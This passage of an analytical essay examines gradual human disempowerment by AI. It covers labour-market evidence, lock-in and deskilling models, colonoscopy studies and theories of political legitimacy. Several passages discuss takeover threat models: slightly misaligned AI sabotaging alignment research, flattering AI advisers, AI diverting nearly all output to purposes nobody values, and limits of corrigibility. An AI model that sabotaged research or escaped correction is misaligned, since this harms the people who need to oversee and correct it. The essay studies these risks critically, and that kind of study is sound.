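When people lose influence in one system, they also lose ways to defend their influence in the others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue may pass the laws the companies want, which lead to more automation. Meanwhile, AI-generated culture may persuade voters that these changes are progress, or make it harder for them to organise.

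A small loss of influence need not become a total one. If every point of influence people lose causes a further *r* points of loss elsewhere, and those losses spread in the same way, an initial loss of two points grows to a total of four when *r* is 0.5 and 20 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues describe many channels through which losses could spread, but they do not estimate their strength. Davidson asked why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't reinforce one another and keep doing so. Voters with money and good information can elect governments that protect both. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that economic and cultural influence were closely linked but thought they could easily go wrong together.

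People may try to use a system that still works to fix one that doesn't, but this can shift the problem without solving it. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the state can pay them an income. They then depend on the state instead of employers, at a time when the state needs them less. Unlike a worker who can leave a bad employer for another, someone who lives on state payments has only their vote to protect that income.

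The tax proposed in *Position* has a similar drawback. It would charge for AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and the revenue could support displaced workers. But a government funded mainly by this tax would depend on AI much as an oil state depends on oil. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass the tax soon, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Once that reason is gone, however, a later government could keep the tax and stop sharing the revenue.

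Davidson suggests that the government use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without needing a new vote each year. This would make them less dependent on the state, though they would still need it to respect their property.

### From loss to irreversible loss

A loss of influence becomes practically irreversible once the people who object to it can no longer undo it. If a country's citizens decided after decades of automation that they had made a mistake, a strike would not stop the machines, and a boycott would achieve little if most sales were between companies. They could elect a party that promised to restrict AI, but the new government would depend on AI for revenue, defence and advice. People might also have forgotten how to do the work themselves, as the next section discusses.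 Owners of AI companies could help, but they would lose money by doing so, and any government that slowed down alone might fall behind its rivals.

All of these means would have worked better a generation earlier. The argument is about more than unemployment, because the automation that gives people a reason to object also takes away their leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues make this outcome plausible but don't prove it. They write that disempowerment would be global and permanent. The reasoning about lost leverage explains why it might last a long time, but permanence would also require that no later split among the owners, failure of the machines or change of heart ever gave people another chance. Most of the paper's detail concerns the loss of influence, which is only half of Sienicki and Sienicki's test for permanent disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also write that nobody has a concrete,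 plausible plan for stopping the process, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution either. But the lack of a plan in 2025 is weak evidence that nobody could devise one over several decades of watching the problem develop.

One of Davidson's main objections is that a coup may succeed before anyone can respond, whereas a gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand it, with powerful AI to help them. He also doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. If it were aligned well enough to do honest research, millions of copies could work on improving alignment. If it sabotaged that research, the danger would be an AI takeover of the more familiar kind. He guesses that scenarios in which all people lose power even though developers have solved the technical alignment problem are about a tenth as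 likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

Time helps people only if they still have leverage when they decide to act. A society might take twenty years to establish that it has a problem and lose most of its bargaining power in that time. One of Kulveit's co-authors also questioned whether leaders would want to act. Some might accept a deal in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI do as it pleased afterwards, and each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same.

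Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the case himself. In his scenario, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete to use AI that does not seek power but is not quite on people's side. People who hand over more control get ahead of their neighbours. They adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI's own projects have value or that nobody need care what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI advisers that flatter them to ones that warn them. A shrinking minority objects but must use the same systems to keep its share of the wealth. Eventually people receive a tiny part of what the AI systems produce, and more than 99% goes to purposes that no person values. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought changes so large were unlikely.

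A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, argued that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would help by keeping reversal technically possible, but somebody must also have the authority and the wish to reverse course. For example, an AI that accepts correction only from a company's board does not help the people the company has stopped employing.

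### What the labour market shows so far

The argument assumes that AI will replace human work on a large scale. By late 2026 there were signs of a small shift in American office jobs, but its cause was uncertain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to the report, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers think this gap arose because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off.

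White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 and was about 1.5 million below its trend. The other 800,000 is growth that did not happen, and that figure depends on the trend one chooses. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's website is bolder and begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

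Comparing industries gives the best evidence that AI is involved. In industries where AI use was widespread, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share had hardly changed. This makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation, but industries that adopted AI early, such as software, may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

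Drago and Laine predicted something like this in *The Intelligence Curse*. They describe "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring at entry level and then lay people off at higher and higher levels. The 2026 figures fit the first stage, but they would look much the same if companies were only correcting earlier over-hiring. Layoffs that spread to more senior staff while interest rates fell would be better evidence for the theory.

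However, the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs while office work lost 700,000, so there were about 3.7 million more jobs overall than in April 2023. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Around 11 million workers might have to change occupation, though, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The projection does not test what would happen if AI could also do the new jobs.

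Dependence is already part of the policy debate. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments, and to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report his argument that a tight job market gives workers options. These jobs would preserve some implicit influence if the public really needed the work, because carers, unlike people who receive payments, can strike. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million for education, training and incentives to keep people working. Its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of the organisations developing the technology are also involved in the response to it.

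Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that is only about 1% of American employment, and the people who did not get those jobs can still vote. A more direct sign of disempowerment would be a large and lasting drop in labour's share of GDP, together with governments raising most of their revenue from AI. But the shortfall does suggest how a gradual loss of influence could go unnoticed. When a factory closes, the town knows when the jobs went and which employer to protest against, but a graduate whom nobody hires may never learn whether AI was a reason.

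## How dependence and lost skills become hard to reverse

Graduates whom nobody hires never learn the job. If this goes on long enough, people who want to take work back from AI may have the right to do so but no longer know how. They may also find that their customers, software and colleagues have adapted to AI doing the work. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how people's choices depend on what others choose. Models of lost skill are newer, and there is much less evidence for them.

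### How an early lead settles the matter

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modeled buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer's payoff from a technology is a fixed amount plus *r* for every earlier buyer who chose it, because technologies often improve with use. Each buyer chooses the technology with the higher payoff and keeps it permanently.

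Suppose A and B are two AI systems for handling insurance claims, and *r* is 1. At the start, an insurer that prefers A would get 10 from A and 7.5 from B. For an insurer that prefers B, the figures are reversed. If the first three buyers happen to prefer A, an insurer that prefers B would then get 10.5 from A and 10 from B, so it buys A, as does every insurer after it.

The first system to get three buyers ahead wins, no matter how long that takes. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to choose either system, and on average it takes nine buyers for one to get three ahead. Both systems start with an even chance of winning. If the first buyer chooses A, A's chance rises to two thirds, and if the second buyer also chooses A, it rises to five sixths.

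Small subsidies work only early on. After three sales of A and none of B, a payment of 0.6 would be enough to persuade the next insurer that prefers B to buy it. After 20 sales of A, the payment would have to exceed 17.5.

The winner may also be the worse system in the long run. Suppose all buyers are alike, system A starts out worth 10 and gains 1 with each sale, and system B starts out worth 8 and gains 2. The first buyer sensibly chooses A, which increases A's lead, and nobody ever tries B. After 20 sales A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 48 if everyone had bought it.

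Arthur's model leaves out some ways of escaping lock-in, such as buyers waiting or a supplier cutting its price to win them over. Arthur also imagined an island where drivers gradually settle on one side of the road. He thought small inducements to individual drivers would probably not get them to switch sides. A government could still order everyone to switch on the same day.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, alters the model because widespread use of AI might make its results worse. The benefit to each person of delegating work to AI becomes:

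*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *r* × *n*

- *n* is the number of people who delegate.
- *U*(*n*) is the benefit that each of them gets.
- *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results they actually obtain.
- *C* is the cost of obtaining those results, mainly in effort.
- *r* is the gain to each person when one more person does the same.

Quality may rise at first, but beyond a critical number of users (Hila's *n*†), it falls as errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. A made-up example shows why people might keep delegating anyway. Let *C* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.01. When hardly anyone delegates, quality is 0.9 and the benefit is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. When 100 people delegate, quality has fallen by a third to 0.6, but the benefit has risen to 0.6/0.5 + 1, or 2.2. A careful worker who produces quality of 0.95 at a cost of 1 gets a benefit of only about 0.95.

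Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in. Careful users start to accept whatever the AI produces because they would otherwise fall behind. Hila considers this lock-in only temporarily stable, since it could break down if undetected errors multiplied. Employers and regulators could also change the payoffs by requiring audits or a record of where each result came from. The argument is theoretical, and Hila does not estimate *n*†.

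### Why undoing the cause may not be enough

Some systems do not return to their earlier state when the pressure that changed them is withdrawn. Scientists call this hysteresis, and a standard model of it is:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the state of the system, d*x*/d*t* is how fast it is changing, and *r* is an outside influence, unrelated to Arthur's *r*. In the case of AI dependence, a high *x* means that an organisation can do its work without AI, a low *x* means that it cannot, and *r* falls as the pressure to delegate grows. The system comes to rest where *r* + *x* − *x*³ equals zero.

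When *r* is 0, the system can rest at either *x* = 1 or *x* = −1. Suppose it starts at 1 and *r* slowly falls. *x* declines smoothly to about 0.58 as *r* reaches about −0.385. At this threshold, the upper resting point disappears and *x* drops to about −1.15. Returning *r* to 0 now brings *x* back only to −1. *x* jumps to the upper state again only when *r* rises above about +0.385.

| *r* | *x* as *r* falls from 0 | *x* as *r* rises again |
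|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | Not reached | 1.16 |
| +0.38 | Not reached | −0.63 |
| +0.20 | Not reached | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The numbers have no units, and nobody has shown that an organisation's skills follow this equation. Even in the model, the loss is not strictly irreversible, because pushing *r* above +0.385 reverses it. (Whether crossing a threshold counts as a triggering event is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

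In a simpler system, where d*x*/d*t* = *r* + 1 − *x*, *x* also declines smoothly as *r* falls, but it recovers fully once *r* returns to 0. Someone who had measured only the early decline could not tell this system from the model above. They would have to return *r* to 0 and see whether *x* recovered.

### Models of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to human skill when AI takes over the practice that maintains it. Skill, *H*, and the share of tasks people delegate, *D*, both run from 0 to 1. The capability of the AI, *K*, is on the same scale as skill. If everyone delegates at the same rate, the two equations are:

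d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, at a rate that depends on α, and they forget as they delegate more, at a rate that depends on β. People who already have some skill learn faster, and ε, set at 0.01, gives people with no skill a small capacity to learn. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ).

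Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and found that a better AI can leave people much less capable, which is the paradox in their paper's title. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability, *K*, was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. They estimated the critical level of *K* at about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

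They also claim that a society that had delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover, and give 1/(αε), or 100/α, as the rough timescale. Their equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop using AI completely, *D* is 0, and skill rises from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. In their own sensitivity test, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 made recovery only 2.8 times longer. Recovery could still take centuries if α is very small, as it is when they fit the model to national school test scores, but at that rate a beginner would also need centuries to learn the skill.

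In the model, people stay dependent mainly because the AI is still available. As long as it is better than they are, they keep delegating and never get the practice they need. This is practical irreversibility, and it could end if somebody had the authority to make people practise.

The results are less encouraging about how much practice people would need. With *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their long-run skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but people still have less than a third of full capability. Requiring 40% raised long-run skill to 0.528.

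Park and colleagues estimated their model's β from studies of students, doctors, GPS users and airline pilots, using a single measured decline for each. For the pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

Based on benchmark scores, GPT-4 was at 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and later models are well beyond it. Park and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work. But if the figures are roughly right, large losses of skill should already be visible wherever people delegate most of their work.

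Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), also find a threshold, but for society's shared knowledge. In their model, people who make the effort to learn something also add to a stock of general knowledge that others can use. Good AI advice gives them less reason to make that effort. If they cut back sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets excellent personal advice. People are generally best off with AI of intermediate accuracy.

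In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and do not overlap, and argues that including older people would change its conclusions about stability. This criticism is reasonable because, in real societies, people who learned without AI can go on teaching for decades. Their teaching should at least delay a collapse, though it would not prevent one if the young saw no reason to learn.

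### What researchers have measured

The best-known study of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

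Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association.

A comparison of two periods cannot rule out the effects of other changes that winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study also cannot show whether any loss of skill is permanent, because the centres kept using AI and the data stop after three months.

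A Norwegian trial did take the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
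|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. Three of the experienced doctors did worse after using AI than before, and three did better. The results do not rule out a modest loss of skill, especially because some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

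Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary and faded once doctors no longer had AI. Their trial is compatible with this but does not show it, because they did not test the doctors without AI during the middle phase and so could not have observed a loss followed by a recovery. The two studies may also have measured different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed small growths, which the Norwegian count would partly leave out.

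*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' diagnostic work and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though the survey did not measure their performance.

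Other studies suggest that how people use a tool matters. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the gap. Park and colleagues treat this as preliminary support for their account of recovery, but the experiment compared groups who had learned in different ways and did not follow anyone who lost a skill and then tried to regain it.

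Pilots who relied on automation kept most of their manual flying skill but got worse at the thinking that the automation had taken over. Members of a profession could therefore pass a test of the skills they still practise even though they have lost others that nobody thought to test.

### When AI learns from the people it advises

People could lose independent judgment as well as skill. As described earlier, Qiu and colleagues model a loop in which an AI learns people's beliefs, repeats them back and makes everyone overconfident. They ran a simulation to see whether something similar would happen in ordinary language, with GPT-4.1-Nano playing both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from an online debating forum.

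The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's opinions, yet opinion converged near one extreme on all four topics. But the simulated people were told to consult the authority, had a preset level of trust in it, and received no new evidence about the world. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can push opinion towards an extreme when little else influences it.

Qiu and colleagues then examined 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The sudden drops after new versions, mentioned earlier, are harder to attribute to other influences, because most of those change gradually. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell on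 all six measures after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

These data cannot show that anyone's beliefs became fixed, because a person who stops discussing religion with a chatbot may still be thinking about it. Qiu and colleagues are not sure why the drops occurred and propose randomised trials to find out. It would also be useful to have some participants stop using AI for several months and see whether their views became more varied again.

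The design of the AI may also affect how easily people can correct a shared error. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data robustly improves learning across a broad range of settings, but if it updates slowly enough, some ways do. Several local systems trained on nearby or specialised data also do better than one global system. With local systems, the neighbours of a group that had gone wrong might not share its error.

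### When retraining or a new supplier would help

Reliance on AI can leave individuals, societies and countries vulnerable to disruption. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress* (2026), by Jaeho Kim and colleagues, describes scenarios that range from a person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure, and warns that a service outage or an international conflict could make the damage much worse. The lost ability might go unnoticed until then, because a clerk who cannot write a report without AI, or a ministry full of such clerks, can work normally while AI is available.

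Organisations can be dependent in several ways at once. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes reliance on a software platform, on a provider of computing infrastructure, and on the AI models and tools used to produce software. An agency might own all its code and still be unable to change it without one company's AI. To avoid this, it would need to keep alternatives available for everything from its data and interfaces to its procedures for evaluating AI.

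Switching suppliers helps when the problem lies with a particular supplier. A hospital that can replace one polyp detector with another has some protection against price rises and outages, but its doctors will be no better at finding polyps unaided. A country that buys from three foreign companies instead of one is not much safer if all three answer to the same government. Switching also takes some skill. If nobody at a government agency can judge whether a new supplier's code works, the agency has to trust the supplier.

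Retraining can restore a lost skill if there are still people to teach it, so the last few experts matter far more than their share of the work would suggest. Suppose a welfare office needs 1,000 staff who can decide claims without AI, only 20 still can, and each of them can train five others a year. If everyone they train also teaches, there will be 120 after one year, 720 after two and more than enough during the third. Starting with two teachers instead of 20 delays this by only about a year. With none, the office would have to reconstruct the work from manuals and old files, or find teachers elsewhere.

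Trainees also need real cases to practise on and a reason to make the effort. If AI decides claims faster and better, a manager who sets aside a fifth of them for training will have to defend the extra delays and mistakes. The office would have to accept them every year, because skills would fade again if the practice stopped.

An MIT summary of the knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar recommends something similar for a whole society. A temporary ban on agentic AI (AI that acts on people's behalf) would let public knowledge recover above the tipping point, and a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy would then keep people learning. In principle, a society could recover this way, but only if its government could enforce both measures while other countries kept using better AI. People who had already lost much of their influence over the economy and the state would find it harder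 to insist on these measures.

Both colonoscopy studies followed doctors who had first learned to work without AI. The Polish doctors had between 8 and 39 years of experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. If these doctors lose some of their skill, they may only need practice to recover it. Doctors who have used AI since their first day of training would have to learn to work without it for the first time.

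## What it would mean to lose political legitimacy for good

Citizens could end up like doctors who have always worked with AI and have no earlier practice to return to. If AI systems draft the laws, explain them and answer the complaints, people may grow up without ever judging a government for themselves. Whether that government would still be legitimate depends partly on which of two senses of the word is meant.

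### The right to rule and the belief in it

In the descriptive sense, a government is legitimate if people believe it is entitled to rule. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way and thought this belief made a political order more stable than self-interest or habit could. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate only if it has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) draws a related distinction between an effective authority, which claims the right to rule and gets enough people to go along with it, and a legitimate authority, which has that right.

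A government can lose its right to rule while people still believe it has that right, and it can also lose their belief while keeping the right. Suppose it wins an honest election, but a forged video convinces most voters that it stuffed the ballot boxes. It still has the right to rule, but most voters no longer think so. If it really did stuff the boxes and nobody found out, it would lose the right but voters would still believe it had won fairly. An opinion poll would detect only the loss of belief.

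Polls and rallies can also give a false picture of what people believe. Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, distinguishes true believers from opportunists, who oppose a regime but behave as if they supported it. One of his examples is Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafez al-Assad, where people acted as if they revered him.

How a government could permanently lose the right to rule depends on where that right comes from. John Locke based it on consent, which people give when a state is founded and continue to give or refuse as they judge its performance. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people better act on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A very capable AI administration might pass Raz's test even if nobody could vote it out, but it would be illegitimate under any theory that requires citizens to take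 an equal part in political decisions. People who accept different theories could therefore disagree about whether the same change had destroyed legitimacy or increased it.

David Hume argued against Locke that almost all states began in violence. If he was right, few governments have ever had the kind of consent Locke required, and whether people could still give or refuse consent matters more than whether they originally gave it.

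### What could become irreversible

A government that has lost the right to rule can often regain it, for example by holding the election it cancelled. The loss would be permanent only if people lost something they need to give or withdraw consent, such as the procedures for doing so, the ability to judge their rulers, or preferences independent of those rulers.

Procedures are probably the easiest to restore, but a procedure can remain in place without serving its purpose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that agencies may use AI in ways that weaken reason-giving, public participation, record-keeping and appeals. If a system refuses someone a benefit and cannot explain why, the refusal will look arbitrary even if it is correct, and the claimant will have no reasons to contest on appeal.

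*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI derives any legitimacy it has from the people and institutions that use it. An institution outside the AI system must therefore be able to demand reasons and correct mistakes. That works only if somebody there can tell a good reason from a bad one. This ability would be harder to restore than a procedure, because it needs teachers and practice. Independent preferences might be even harder to restore, since people who had lost them could keep their votes and skills but never want to use them against their rulers.

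### Sahoo's three mechanisms

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers an account of how governments could lose the ability to judge. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. Three mechanisms turn it into a lasting loss:

- **Salience capture.** AI systems that select information favour whatever attracts attention, so governments spend on visible emergencies. A government might pay for flood relief every year and keep putting off flood defences.
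- **Capacity cascade.** Managers move analysts from long-term work to the latest crisis, and experts who wanted to do long-term work leave. Fewer people can then question what the AI recommends.
- **Value lock-in.** The AI systems keep pursuing the values their designers gave them, while people's own values change. Systems built around the values of 2026 might still be allocating budgets in 2050, when nobody is able to challenge them.

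Each mechanism strengthens the next. An institution with fewer experts delegates more and so loses more expertise, and fixed values make it less able to resist pressure in the next crisis. Past what Sahoo calls the reversibility threshold, normal institutional processes cannot restore what people have lost, because rebuilding would require large, sustained spending that competes with AI systems already doing the work. The loss is then irreversible in practice, since the institution could in principle pay to rebuild but has no incentive to.

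Sahoo also gives an equation for human decision-making capacity, *C*:

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − δ*D* − α)

*D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, or about 94% over 15 years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these values, 40 to 50 with milder ones and 8 to 12 with harsher ones, and concludes that a threshold exists in every case.

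But the equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise, even if the institution stops using AI and retrains its staff. The model therefore assumes irreversibility, and varying δ and α cannot test that assumption. Sahoo leaves open where the threshold would lie for real institutions.

Sahoo's argument is conceptual, and its one historical case is also weak. By Sahoo's classification, US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because $92 billion is 52% of only $177 billion and the federal government spends trillions. The percentages seem to compare prevention with emergency spending alone. Budgets also do not measure expertise, and officials made most of these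 spending decisions before AI could have had much influence on them.

Sahoo's most useful idea here is "legitimacy laundering", in which formal channels for objection make it acceptable to delegate more decisions to AI. Suppose a ministry opens a public register where anyone can challenge an AI decision. People see that the ministry records and reviews every objection, so they trust it more, and the ministry uses that trust to delegate more decisions. In Sahoo's version, the auditors are also AI systems and almost no challenge succeeds, but the public does not notice. Public belief in the government's legitimacy then persists or even grows while the government's right to rule weakens.

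Sahoo gives no real example of this. A low success rate would not prove it, since an office that upholds 20 objections out of 10,000 may be ignoring people or may have made very few mistakes. The simulation doesn't seem to include the effect. Sahoo writes that registers of this kind can speed up disempowerment, yet in the simulation they and similar measures delay the threshold from about 18 years to 25.

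### Rulers who choose what the public wants

Laundering leaves people's preferences alone but misleads them about whether anyone is listening. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models rulers who change those preferences. In each period, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances it cannot predict, and needs majority support to enact either. It can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

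With a single elite, opinion never moves away from an even split and usually moves towards it. Suppose 80% of the public supports policy A. The elite gets its way as long as it wants A, but if it comes to want B, it has to win over 30% of the population. If the public is evenly divided, the elite can get either policy by persuading very few people, so division protects it against changes in its own preferences. Cheaper persuasion, which Kunievsky expects from AI, brings opinion to an even split faster, and the elite then keeps it there.

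The result changes when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because an evenly divided public is as easy for the rival to win over as for the elite in office. Competition can then make the public more united, since the elite in office may prefer to build a majority so large that its rival will not find it worth overturning. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

How large that majority must be depends on the price of persuasion. As an illustration, suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the rival, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs *k* × *x*². In the two-period version of the model, the rival will shift opinion by at most √(1/*k*):

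| Cost of persuasion (*k*) | Largest shift the rival would pay for | Smallest majority safe from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 points | 66% |
| 10 | 32 points | 82% |
| 4 | 50 points | 100% |
| 2 | Any shift it needs | None |

When persuasion takes very few resources, either elite can overturn the other's majority, so neither gains by building one. In Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest, opinion then returns to an even split. Competition between elites helps prevent that split only while persuasion still takes considerable resources.

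This would damage legitimacy in a way election observers could easily miss. Every policy has majority support, as the constitution requires, but the majority never stops the elite from doing anything. The model also applies to an elite that sincerely wants what is best for the public.

The model assumes that persuasion works and leaves out much that could interfere with it. Opinion changes only when the elite in power acts to change it, so citizens' own experience never changes their minds, and the opposition cannot persuade anyone until it takes office. "Polarization" here means only an even split, whether or not the two sides dislike each other. These are reasons to doubt that a real public would keep the opinions an elite had led it to adopt.

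### A population made to endorse its rulers

Rulers could go further and design subjects who approve of them. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers this much more likely after AGI than a dictatorship whose subjects secretly dislike it. The subjects would all be true believers, with no opportunists of the Syrian kind, and the regime would not need to watch them because it would know that none would ever rebel. Such a regime would be locked in by most of the tests described earlier, even though nobody living under it would object.

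The best argument that this regime would be legitimate comes from the philosopher Amanda Greene. In *Legitimacy without Liberalism* (2017), she defends Weber's concept as a moral standard, under which a state is legitimate when its subjects regard its claim to rule as valid. A state with this support can keep the peace with very little violence or intimidation, which is good for everyone. Greene and Ilaria Cozzaglio later argued that such support counts even when the rulers' own power produced it.

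Cozzaglio and Greene were answering Bernard Williams, who held that people's acceptance of power does not count if that same power produced it. Williams wanted a standard that came from politics itself and not from prior moral principles. *Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) sets out their reply, which is that calling it wrong for rulers to shape beliefs relies on a moral principle, while calling it incompatible with true political rule assumes the conclusion. If Cozzaglio and Greene are right, the designed citizens' support makes their ruler legitimate, though the lock-in might still be harmful in other ways, perhaps to foreigners or animals.

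Greene's dissertation, *Legitimacy and democracy*, suggests a stricter version, in which acceptance has to rest on people's own assessment of how well their rulers govern. Two designed populations could be equally loyal today, but if the ruler let their children starve, one would turn against him while the other kept praising him. The second population is not assessing how he governs, so its praise would not make him legitimate under this version.

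The main argument against counting manufactured endorsement toward legitimacy concerns adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016) uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox thinks this only because he cannot have the grapes, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him, even though doing so would be harmless if satisfying wants were all that mattered. The foreword to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. People would then be satisfied whatever anyone did to them, so their satisfaction could not help us choose between policies. The same would be true if a ruler could design perfectly contented subjects.

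But some adaptation is sensible, as when someone gives up on a singing career and comes to love teaching. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell which ones are. This works for the teacher, who can compare both lives, but a ruler who shapes his subjects' preferences could also shape how they appraise them. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes at first, these subjects may never have wanted freedom. That makes it harder to say that anyone has taken something from them, but their approval is still not independent evidence in the ruler's favour.

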